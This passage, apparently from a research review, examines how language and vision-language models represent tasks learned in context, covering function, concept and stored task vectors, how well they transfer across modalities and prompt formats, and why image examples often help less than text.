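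Nikankin and colleagues then replaced part of one version's components with the corresponding part from the other. Replacing the components at the question and the last token hardly reduced the performance of the selected components. Replacing those that process the list or picture reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components. The model therefore does similar work for text and images at the question and the last token, but largely with different components. Both versions state the question in words, so the result concerns how a model applies a task, not how it infers one from examples.

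### Newer models and other modalities

Work on newer VLMs confirms that image examples can produce usable vectors, but it doesn't test transfer from text. *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models* (Shi, Wei and Inoue, 2026) took vectors from prompts with three image demonstrations about attributes such as shape, color and size. In Idefics, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, adding the vector to a prompt without demonstrations gave nearly the same accuracy as including the demonstrations.

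Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied Todd and colleagues' method to OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The model is given a picture and the name of one object in it, and has to name the object in a certain relation to the first, such as "above". As in language models, a few heads in the intermediate layers had most of the effect. In a test with unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL scored 21.3% with demonstrations and 23.3% with the function vector. Fine-tuning the vector on 1,000 examples, without changing the model, raised the score to 72.2%. Qwen3-VL can evidently apply a much better vector for these relations than the one it forms from four pictures.

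Cross-modal transfer itself has support from models that generate images as well as text. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied directions for concepts such as happy and sad, not vectors for tasks. For each concept, they averaged the difference between hidden states over 100 matched pairs:

v = (1/100) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

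A text pair might be "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and an image pair is two edits of one picture, such as one happy and one sad. The subtraction removes what the two members share, including most of what marks them as text or image. Luo and colleagues instead replaced a whole hidden state, which transfers this shared information too.

Zeng and colleagues added the vectors to the hidden states of newly generated tokens and had a language model judge whether the output had shifted toward the concept. In UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model, text vectors had 84% of the effect of image vectors on generated images, and image vectors had 74% of the effect of text vectors on generated text. In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, but mainly because the image vectors were weak. Transfer also depended on the concept. Emotion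 transferred well in both directions, size transferred well from text to images but poorly the other way, and left versus right mostly failed to transfer.

Across concepts, vectors that pointed in more similar directions transferred better. But vectors can transfer even when their similarity is low. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.24 between text-derived and image-derived emotion vectors in Qwen3-VL. Adding the text-derived vectors at the image tokens still raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 on one set of photographs and 4.77 on another, close to the effect of the image-derived vectors.

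Two vectors can have the same effect even if their cosine similarity is low. Suppose each has length one and is the sum of a shared part, which affects the answer, and a part of its own, which does not. If all these parts are orthogonal, the cosine similarity is a², where a is the length of the shared part. A similarity of 0.24 then gives a ≈ 0.49, and the vectors have equal effects because they have the same shared part. The same could be true of task vectors, so a low similarity between those from text and image examples would be compatible with good transfer. Luo and colleagues used cosine similarity only to compare a VLM's vectors with those of its language model, not to compare vectors from text and image examples.

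Research on the mechanisms of ICL in speech is at an earlier stage. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to analyze the role of induction heads there. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) compares speech and text, but it studies neurons that respond selectively to a particular language rather than a task. The sets of neurons found in speech and in text overlapped by 45% to 47% in Qwen2-Audio but by only 5% to 7% in SeamlessM4T, so the amount of sharing can differ greatly between models.

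## Does the representation survive a change of format?

Luo and colleagues' examples could show a country as a word or a flag, but they always had the same "Q:" and "A:" labels and a short text answer. The same relation can also appear in very different kinds of prompt. For instance, a model can give the opposite of "hot" by writing "cold" or by choosing the right letter from four options. Whether the model's representation of the relation survives this change of format depends on what "survives" means.

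### Invariance and portability

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define invariance exactly. A network f represents a relation invariantly if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

where x is a prompt that demonstrates the relation, and T is a set of changes that preserve it, such as translating the prompt or turning it into a multiple-choice question. The equation is not enough by itself, because a network that formed the same vector for every prompt would satisfy it. The vectors must also differ between relations. No real model meets this standard perfectly, so researchers ask whether vectors for one relation in different formats are more alike than vectors for different relations.

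Todd and colleagues call a vector portable if adding it makes the model perform the task in contexts unlike those it came from. Adding the vector had this effect in their 20 other prompt templates.

A task vector from one format can work in another even if the two formats produce vectors with a low cosine similarity, as with the emotion vectors from text and images. This can happen if the vectors share the part that later layers use. For example, suppose each vector is the sum of a relation part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, and the parts for different relations and formats are all orthogonal. Two vectors for the same relation in different formats then have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, while two vectors for different relations in the same format have a similarity of 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9.

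In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that the similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted how well one would work in the other's template, across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After accounting for the task, similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variance. The experiment used 12 tasks with eight templates each, and each vector was the average residual stream with demonstrations minus the average without them. On plurals, antonyms and past tense, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points when a vector was used in a different template.

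However, every template named the task, as in "The opposite of X is" or "antonym(X) =". The vector may therefore only have had to make the model act on a relation that the prompt already specified.

### The same relation in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested invariance with a larger change of format. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, in open-ended prompts in another language (French or Spanish), and in English multiple-choice prompts that ask for a letter. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

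Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 70B, vectors from the same question type had a mean similarity of 0.90, apparently across all seven relations, so question type shaped the vectors far more than the relation did. Changing the language mattered less, as Opiełka and colleagues (2025) found that function vectors from open-ended prompts in two languages grouped by relation.

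The vectors still clustered by format when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself, so the switch from words to letters in the answers does not cause the clustering. Differences in which heads each format uses don't fully explain it either. Three heads in Llama 70B ranked among the ten most important in every format. Their outputs grouped by relation within multiple-choice prompts, but the outputs for one relation were still nearly orthogonal between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts.

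Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors contain no abstract representation of the relation that is linearly accessible in every format. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the invented vectors above have about the same similarities as the real ones even though they were built to share a part that represents the relation. Subtracting each format's average vector would reveal that shared part, so it would be useful to try the same subtraction on the real vectors.

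The multiple-choice questions may also have made the relations look more alike than they are. The three wrong options were random answers to other questions about the same relation. For example, the options for "spherical" were "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy". A model can choose "flat" because it is the only word connected with "spherical", without inferring that the task is to give an antonym. The same strategy works for plurals and translations. Function vectors for different relations may therefore be similar here partly because the model can treat all the questions as one task.

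### Selecting heads for what they represent

To find a representation that changes less with format, Opiełka and colleagues chose attention heads by representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each head, they

1. recorded its output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts;
2. computed the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts;
3. labeled each pair 1 if the two prompts demonstrated the same relation, in whatever format, and 0 otherwise;
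4. calculated the rank correlation between the similarities and the labels.

For example, two relations, antonyms and plurals, each shown in open-ended and multiple-choice form, give four prompts and six pairs of prompts. Two pairs share a relation, two share a format and two share neither. A head scores 1 if its outputs have a similarity of 0.9 for the pairs with the same relation and 0.1 for the rest. It scores −0.5 if the similarity is 0.9 for the pairs with the same format and 0.1 for the rest.

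The concept vector (CV) is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest RSA scores. A function vector is built the same way, except that its heads are chosen by their causal effect on the answer. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, but those from the same question type still had a mean similarity of 0.55, so some information about format remained.

The top five CV heads and the top five FV heads were in similar layers, but they shared no heads in any of the four models. Two random sets of five would rarely overlap either, so this shows only that the two methods don't pick out the same heads. In Llama 8B, the top 100 of each kind shared 28 heads, whereas two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 10. The two properties therefore tend somewhat to occur in the same heads, although the strongest heads for each are different.

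### Steering a prompt that contains two tasks

Opiełka and colleagues compared the effects of the two kinds of vector by putting two tasks in one prompt. Three examples showed the target relation ("indoor → outdoor") and two showed English-to-French translation ("add → ajouter"). Models tended to continue with translation, and the researchers added a vector at the last token to steer them toward the target relation.

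Given the query "salty", Llama 70B assigned 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
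| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from French prompts promoted "su" and "dou", presumably the beginnings of the French antonyms "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket, which is part of the answer format rather than an antonym. The concept vector promoted "sweet" whichever prompts it came from.

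Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. The vectors therefore seem to carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language, while the translation examples in the prompt determine which language. The effect was substantial only in the two larger models.

With concept vectors, the prompt also determines the language of the answer. In another test, the prompt mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish to English. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts steered the model toward the Spanish antonym, not the English one. This is good evidence that they represent "antonym" rather than "English antonym".

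The "salty" example is probably a favorable one, though. The paper reports one setting per model for the number of heads and the strength of the vectors, chosen on antonym prompts for the best average effect across the formats. For Llama 70B, the setting was five heads with their outputs multiplied by ten. In the 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues found that concept vectors worked best at ten times their natural strength, but function vectors worked best at their natural strength. Multiplying a function vector by ten may have exaggerated its signals about format.

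Across the relations, concept vectors from other formats had a positive effect more often than function vectors did. Opiełka and colleagues also compared the model's output probabilities after adding vectors from different formats, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in every model. Weak vectors also give a low divergence, because they hardly change the output, so this finding is more convincing together with results like those for "salty", where the concept vectors had large effects.

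Concept vectors are more stable across formats, but function vectors usually had a larger effect when the vector came from the same format as the prompt. In prompts without any examples, concept vectors did almost nothing. For antonyms, the 2025 paper reports that function vectors reached 58% accuracy without examples in Llama 70B, compared with 2% for concept vectors. In Llama 8B, the figures were 50% and 14%. Concept vectors apparently strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains but can't introduce one.

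Transfer from multiple choice is also less reliable than the table suggests. In the 2025 paper, antonym vectors of both kinds had almost no effect when taken from multiple-choice prompts. That experiment used only the top three CV heads, selected with fewer relations, so the result may depend on which heads go into the vector.

### Do the concept-vector heads affect behavior?

Opiełka and colleagues checked whether their causal test had missed the CV heads because it patched between prompts of the same format. They repeated it across formats, for instance by patching a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into a corrupted open-ended prompt. In all six combinations, the five highest-scoring heads included at least one of the usual top five FV heads and none of the top five CV heads.

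This test also shows that a representation can be portable without being invariant. Patching a single FV head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, although function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal. Patching in the opposite direction raised it by at most 0.02, so portability can depend on the direction of transfer.

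Patching one head at a time can miss heads that matter only together. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) instead removed heads cumulatively from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns written in words or symbols, such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. The researchers ranked heads for concept representation by whether the heads' outputs reflected the same pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

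Removing heads in this order hurt accuracy more than removing random heads in all 17 models. The average loss beyond random removal peaked at 20.7 points, compared with 42.6 points for heads ranked by causal effect. CV heads as a group therefore contribute to behavior, at least on this task. This qualifies the conclusion that invariance and causation belong to separate heads. But the 20.7-point loss came after removing 19.5% of all heads, which is about 1,000 heads in Llama 70B. A list that long includes many heads with only moderate scores, and many of its heads may also rank highly by causal effect. The result therefore doesn't show that the few heads in a concept vector contribute to behavior.

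It is still unclear what those few heads do. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that CV heads may detect the relation and FV heads then carry it out, or that the CV heads may belong to a backup circuit that the model rarely needs. The first explanation fits the 2025 paper's finding that concept vectors can encode the right relation even when the model answers incorrectly.

The model can also answer correctly without an invariant representation. Opiełka and colleagues compared the tasks "previous" and "next" on familiar lists, such as the days of the week, with the same tasks on arbitrary rows of letters or words. No head in either Llama model had an RSA score above 0.16, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for relations between words. Llama 70B still answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly, and 62% of those about arbitrary rows. It seems to handle the two as separate tasks, even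 though English uses the same words for both.

### Instructions and demonstrations

An instruction changes the prompt even more than multiple choice does, because it describes the task without showing any answers. To test whether it produces the same function vector, Davidson and colleagues extended Todd and colleagues' method to instructions. They had a larger model write instructions for about 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best on each. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced it with an uninformative text of similar length and probability: random tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They measured how much each head's average output under the real instruction restored the right answer.

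In the best models, adding an instruction function vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts without examples. But most of the top 20 heads for instructions were not among the top 20 for demonstrations. The two sets shared seven heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Random sets would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms partly overlap.

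Some of the difference may come from the replacement prompts. Shuffled demonstrations still show what kind of word the answer should be, but a passage from Wikipedia does not. Heads that convey only the kind of word can therefore score low for demonstrations and high for instructions. The choice among the three replacement texts made little difference to the top heads, but none of the three shows what kind of word the answer should be.

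The effect of instructions is also less concentrated in a few heads. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about equally accurate with instructions (85.1%, averaged over the best five) and with ten demonstrations (84.6%). Yet its top 20 heads for demonstrations had, on average, 2.2 times the effect of its top 20 for instructions. In the other three Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the ratio ranged from 3.6 to 4.8. A vector built from 20 heads therefore captures less of the effect of instructions than of demonstrations.

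Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors, using heads selected for one kind of prompt and outputs recorded on the other. These always worked less well than unmixed vectors. Combining instruction heads with demonstration outputs mostly worked better than combining demonstration heads with instruction outputs. The researchers conclude that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

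The effects of individual heads don't clearly support that conclusion. In demonstration prompts, instruction heads had 16% to 25% of the effect of demonstration heads. In instruction prompts, demonstration heads had 28% to 50% of the effect of instruction heads. So demonstration heads transfer better in relative terms, but Davidson and colleagues compare absolute effects, which are larger for the top heads in demonstration prompts.

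Adding both vectors improved accuracy over either one alone in three of the four models, all except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention and not from each vector containing information the other lacks, since adding the same vector twice sometimes helped about as much. This objection doesn't apply to the improvement Luo and colleagues found in a vision-language model, because they averaged the two vectors instead of adding them.

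### Different components that do similar work

A small overlap between heads does not prove that the model represents the task differently, as Nikankin and colleagues show for text and image versions of the same questions. The sets of components they compared were the smallest that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance, on average 7% of all components for text and 15% for images. Large sets overlap more by chance, so they corrected the overlap with

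corrected overlap = (observed − random) / (1 − random)

where "random" is the overlap between random sets of the same sizes. If real sets overlap by 20% and random ones by 10%, the corrected overlap is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%.

The components that process the question were interchangeable between the two versions, even though their corrected overlap was only 12%. So the overlap Davidson and colleagues found between demonstration and instruction heads is weaker evidence of different representations than the drop in accuracy they saw with mixed vectors.

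The components that process the picture or the text itself were not interchangeable. They seem to differ partly in timing, because the image representations became more similar to those of the matching text only in later layers. Nikankin and colleagues copied the later states of the image tokens back into earlier layers, so that the rest of the model could use them sooner. This raised accuracy on image questions by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text questions. The same treatment usually helped text questions less, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

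### Do these results conflict with cross-modal transfer?

Function vectors change a lot between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, yet a task vector from text examples works on a picture. One reason for the difference is that the experiments extract different things. Luo and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream at the delimiter, which includes everything earlier layers wrote there, including the outputs of the FV and CV heads. Opiełka and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues used only the outputs of a few selected heads. The whole state can contain a shared representation of the task that those outputs lack, and Davidson and colleagues note that their findings may not apply to the kind of task vector Hendel and colleagues extracted.

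The experiments also differ in which part of the prompt they change. Luo and colleagues changed only whether the input appeared as text or as an image, and kept the template and the kind of answer fixed. That is closer to translating an open-ended prompt than to making it multiple choice, and function vectors transfer better under translation. Any information about format in the state would have helped, because the image query needed the same kind of answer as the text examples.

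Luo and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Opiełka and colleagues, because they show that task vectors transfer between formats, not that the vectors are independent of format. A task vector could carry over from words to pictures and still contain a good deal of information about the format of the answer.

Changing the modality and the answer format together would test this. A researcher could take a vector from open-ended text examples of countries and capitals and inject it into a prompt with the Italian flag and four lettered options: Rome, Milan, euro and pizza. All four are related to Italy, so the model could not succeed by choosing the only related word. If it answered with the letter for Rome, the vector would have supplied the relation and the prompt would have determined the format. If it wrote "Rome", the vector would also have carried over the answer format of the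 text examples.

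## Why image examples often help less than text

A model can fail on a few-shot prompt either when forming a representation of the task from the examples or when applying that representation to the query. Wang and Li call these steps task mapping construction and task mapping transfer. They argue that recent VLMs can construct the task mapping from image examples, and that such examples help less than text because the models fail to transfer the mapping to the query.

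### The same puzzle in words and in pictures

Their main test is an odd-one-out puzzle that comes either as a picture or as a sentence. The objects have two colors and two shapes, with one color and one shape in the minority. For example, a picture might contain several black circles, a gray circle and a black star. The answer is "gray" if the task is about color and "star" if it is about shape, and only the examples show which task it is. Half of the test puzzles are about color and half about shape.

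| Model | Text, no examples | Text, four examples | Images, no examples | Images, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 88.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 80.5% | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% | 91.4% | 44.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% | 89.7% | 48.0% | 78.8% |

Without examples, no model scores above 50%, the highest average score possible from guessing between color and shape. With four examples, the smaller Qwen model scores 24.8 points higher with text than with images, but the larger one scores only 4.3 points higher. About 8 points of the reduction come from the larger model scoring lower with text, and the rest from it scoring higher with images. In Gemma-3, the gap shrinks from 18.5 to 10.9 points, mostly because the larger model does better with images.

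The sentence names every color and shape, while the picture requires the model to recognize them. Recognition errors alone probably don't explain the gap, though. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B has to guess the attribute and still scores 45.2% on pictures, it must usually recognize the colors and shapes correctly. A model that recognized them this well and always learned the right attribute would score about 90%, far more than 63.6%. This estimate assumes that the model recognizes rare colors and rare shapes equally well, and that it recognizes them as well in a prompt with five pictures as in a prompt with one.

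More image examples also helped little. On a similar set of puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 65.5% with one image example and 69.1% with four. One example is enough to show whether the answer should be a color or a shape, so the other three mostly repeat the same information.

### Two kinds of error

Wang and Li sorted the wrong answers into two kinds. In the first, the model follows the wrong rule and names the wrong attribute, such as "star" when the examples call for a color. In the second, it follows the right rule but picks the wrong object, such as answering "square" when the rare shape is a star. Both errors were more common with images than with text.

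The two errors don't correspond neatly to construction and transfer. As Wang and Li acknowledge, a model can follow the wrong rule either because it never inferred the right one or because it inferred it but didn't apply it. They treat a wrong object as a failure to apply the task, but a model that inferred the right task but misread the picture would make the same mistake. To separate the two steps, they looked at the model's attention.

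### Attention from the labels and from the query

For each example, Wang and Li measured the attention from the label to three parts of its picture: the correct object, the object that would be correct under the other rule, and everything else. Attention to the correct object peaked clearly in the middle layers, then spread out again in later layers. The peak appeared whether or not the model answered the query correctly, so Wang and Li conclude that the model had constructed the task even when it answered incorrectly.

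The researchers found the same pattern on 50 ordinary questions about images, for which they marked the relevant regions by hand. In the middle layers, attention from the labels to the relevant regions was about three to nine times as strong as attention to the rest of the image.

Attention from "gray" to the gray object is weaker evidence of a task representation than it seems. The label is already in the prompt, so the model may only be matching a word to the thing it names, as it would in any caption. To construct the task, the model also has to represent that all four labels are colors, and attention within each example doesn't show whether it does.

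In the middle layers, the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, barely attended to the examples' labels or the objects they name. This attention rose sharply only in the later layers, after the labels' own attention to those objects had faded. Wang and Li infer that the model forms a representation of the task in earlier layers but tries to retrieve it in later ones, when it is no longer reliable. Attention to the relevant evidence in the late layers was higher on puzzles the model got right than on those it got wrong.

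However, the task could also reach the last token indirectly. The text of the query's question comes after the examples, so it could pick up the task from them earlier. In the text experiments of Bakalova and colleagues, information often passed through such intermediate positions. It would help to measure the same attention in the text version of the puzzle. If it also rises late there, late attention can't be the reason images are harder.

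### Disrupting and strengthening the attention

To get causal evidence, Wang and Li made the model spread its attention evenly across the image tokens.

| Model | No examples | Four image examples | Four image examples, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.6% | 78.5% | 52.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.6% | 72.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |

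(Some of the four-example scores differ from those in the first table, apparently because they come from another set of the same kind of puzzle.)

In three models, this removed at least three-quarters of the examples' benefit. Wang and Li take the result to show that focused attention in the middle layers is necessary for learning from image examples. But Gemma-3-27B's score fell to zero, far below its score without examples. Losing information about the task can't explain that drop, because a model without that information still gets almost half the puzzles right. The change must have damaged the model more generally, and milder damage of the same kind could account for some of the loss in the other models.

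A score near 50% is also ambiguous in this puzzle. A model that can no longer infer whether to name a color or a shape would get about half the answers right. So would a model that correctly infers it should name a color and detects black and gray in the picture, but can't identify which is rarer. Uniform attention could easily cause the second problem, since it averages over each picture, and Wang and Li don't describe the change as limited to the examples' pictures. Sorting the new errors into Wang and Li's two error types would show which problem occurred.

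Wang and Li also tried to repair the transfer. Their method finds the layer where the labels' attention is most concentrated and picks out the image tokens that get more than 1.5 times the average there. In later layers, it strengthens the last token's attention to those tokens. The main formula adds the labels' attention to that of the last token, but this worked less well in practice, so the reported results come from a version that multiplies it:

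ãⱼ = λaⱼ for the selected image tokens, and ãⱼ = aⱼ for the others

Here aⱼ is the last token's attention to image token j, and λ is 2 on the puzzles. The method then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

Across four models and four datasets, the repair raised accuracy by about one point at most. Three of the datasets have 290 test questions each, and in half of the twelve comparisons on them, the repair added exactly one correct answer. If faulty transfer lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by 25 points, a successful repair should have recovered more. But the small gain doesn't refute the explanation, because doubling a very small weight still leaves it small, and more attention to a picture may not give the model the rule.

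A stronger test would take the task vector from the text version of a puzzle and inject it into a run with only the picture. Luo and colleagues found that vectors from text examples improved answers about images. If accuracy in this test rose to nearly 88%, that would show that the model can apply the rule to pictures and that the problem is what it extracts from image examples.

### Do models use the pictures in the examples?

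An image example can also fail because the model makes little use of the image. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) tested seven models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on captioning. When they replaced the pictures in the examples with black ones but kept the captions, most models did about as well as before. Removing the pictures hurt some models, including the base version of Idefics2, but helped the LLaVA models. The harm to Idefics2 probably came from the unfamiliar prompt format, since black pictures caused no such drop.

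The model could easily do without the example pictures in these prompts, because the researchers chose pictures that resembled the query picture, and so the captions already described similar scenes. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the wider problem using Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognizing a task and learning one. Captioning is familiar from training, and a model can pick up the desired style from the example captions alone. The same is true of many ordinary questions about images. A model can therefore improve on benchmarks for these tasks without using the example pictures.

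To rule this out, Chen and colleagues built seven tasks that are impossible to infer without the example pictures. In one, each picture is a clock, and the answer is the product of the two numbers its hands point to. Another is the odd-one-out puzzle that Wang and Li adapted.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small correction that rescales attention to each picture in the first layer. With four examples, one query and 32 attention heads, it has 5 × 32 = 160 adjustable numbers, yet it improved results by up to 10%. This suggests that the models can get more from pictures than they normally do. But they trained the correction on labeled examples of each task, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from better use of the examples in the prompt.

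Tests that appear to require learning can still have shortcuts in the text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* raises this objection to earlier evidence that VLMs can follow unfamiliar rules. If the rule is to flip the answer labels or to reply "I don't know", the model can learn it from the answers without using the pictures. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models also tended to copy the examples' answers when the examples came from a different dataset than the query. Adding more of these examples often lowered accuracy. The models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters and included Gemini 2.0.

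Results with image examples are mixed even in much stronger models. In *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models with up to three examples. All six improved on ordinary questions about images. On a set of visual logic puzzles, three examples lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 32.3% to 27.2% and GPT-5.4's from 37.4% to 35.7%, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 42.4% to 46.3%.

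The researchers also checked whether the models stated the right rule in their reasoning. With one example, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 25.2% of the puzzles correctly but stated the right rule for only 2.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated the right rule for 44.3% of the puzzles without examples and 40.3% with one. The examples therefore gave the models little help with the rule. This may be partly because the researchers chose examples that resembled the query, and similar puzzles don't always share a rule.

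They attribute part of the problem to a bias toward the first picture. Their heatmaps show attention concentrated on that picture, with much less on later examples and the query. Dos Santos and colleagues had found that Idefics2 and the LLaVA models instead attended most to the text at the very start of the prompt and to material near its end, including the query picture.

The two studies examined different models and measured attention differently, so both patterns may be real. dos Santos and colleagues added up the attention that each stretch of the prompt receives. The heatmaps use the largest weight that any position gives to an image token, averaged over the heads. If this maximum covers the whole prompt, it favors the first picture, because more later positions can attend to it. Neither measure shows how much the answer depends on a picture, which would require removing or replacing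 each picture in turn.

### Storing the examples instead of showing them

If a model has trouble using image examples in the prompt, it might do better with a stored summary of them. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for such a summary in MAE-VQGAN, a model that takes only images. Its prompt is a 2 × 2 grid containing an example input, its output, a new input and a blank space for the model to fill in. The tasks include separating an object from its background and restoring color to a gray picture.

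Researchers usually look for a task vector at the last token, where information about the task collects. This model has no such token because it doesn't process the patches of the grid one after another, so Hojel and colleagues recorded the average output of every attention head at many positions for each task. They then searched for a set of these averages that would make the model perform the task when patched into a run without an example.

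With 512 heads, there are 2⁵¹² possible sets even before choosing positions, far too many to try. The search therefore uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns from trial and error. It gives every location a probability of being in the set, samples many sets z, and measures the loss L(z) of the patched model. It then adjusts the parameters θ behind these probabilities using the gradient

E[L(z) ∇ log p(z; θ)]

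Moving against this gradient makes sets with low loss more likely. Because the method tests whole sets, it can find heads that work only in combination.

The model performed the tasks better with the resulting vectors than with the original one-example prompt, and needed 22.5% less computation. The vectors had an advantage because they average over many prompts and come from a search that uses correct outputs. Even so, the result shows that a task learned purely from images can be stored in the outputs of attention heads, here spread over several positions instead of one.

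Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, adapted this search to VLMs. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with four image examples, and average every head's output at the last token.
2. Use REINFORCE and 100 further examples to choose the heads whose averages should go into the model.
3. For a new query without examples, replace the outputs of the chosen heads with their averages.

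The average uses 400 examples, too many to fit in a prompt. In VILA-1.5-8B, 400 pictures would take up 57,600 tokens, seven times the model's limit of 8,192. The table shows accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, and OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge.

| Model | VizWiz: no examples | VizWiz: eight examples | VizWiz: stored vector | OK-VQA: no examples | OK-VQA: eight examples | OK-VQA: stored vector |
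|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 35.2% | 44.3% | 45.6% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 62.0% |
| Idefics2-8B | 31.3% | 43.8% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 28.0% | 44.2% | 55.2% | 32.8% | 36.5% | 40.6% |
| Mantis-LLaMA3-8B | 36.3% | 27.5% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% |

The stored vector did at least as well as eight examples in every case, but nearly all the large gains were on VizWiz. Many VizWiz photographs don't show what the question asks about, and the expected answer is then "unanswerable". A vector that mainly got the model to follow this convention could raise the score a lot. On OK-VQA, where the model needs outside knowledge to answer, the vector scored only 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than eight examples.

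A test with flowers and birds gives better evidence that a stored vector can help a model use pictures. The prompt contained one picture from each of two species, and the model had to match a third picture to one of them. Qwen-VL-7B scored 55.0% on flowers, barely above chance. Adding a vector taken from prompts about other species raised this to 78.1%. The vector can't have contained the answers, so it must have helped the model compare the pictures in the prompt. The other three models already scored above 80% and gained only 1 to 6 points.

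The choice of heads also mattered. On VizWiz, Qwen-VL-7B scored only 36.4% with function vectors, about the same as with no vector, and 37.0% with an adapted version of Hojel and colleagues' method. The heads that Huang and colleagues selected on VizWiz worked on OK-VQA too. Using averages from OK-VQA, VILA-1.5-8B scored 38.3% with those heads, compared with 40.6% with heads chosen on OK-VQA itself. As with function vectors in language models, similar tasks can use the same heads with different values.

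These results fit the idea that a single prompt with image examples produces a noisy version of the task, and that averaging over many prompts removes some of the noise. Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) provide indirect support in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*. They limited how much each group of examples could contribute to the average, then added enough random noise to hide whether any particular example was included. Accuracy on VizWiz fell from 55% to about 50%, still well above the 35% without examples. Most of what makes the vector useful must therefore be common to many examples.

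### Two vectors with different effects

The methods above take their vectors from the model's activations on examples. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, instead train two vectors on questions with known answers and add them to the input embeddings, before the first layer. The readout vector goes to the last token and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". The context vector goes to nearly everything else, including the question and the picture. If group g has N_g tokens and its vector is w_g, each token's embedding e changes to

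e′ = e + w_g / √N_g

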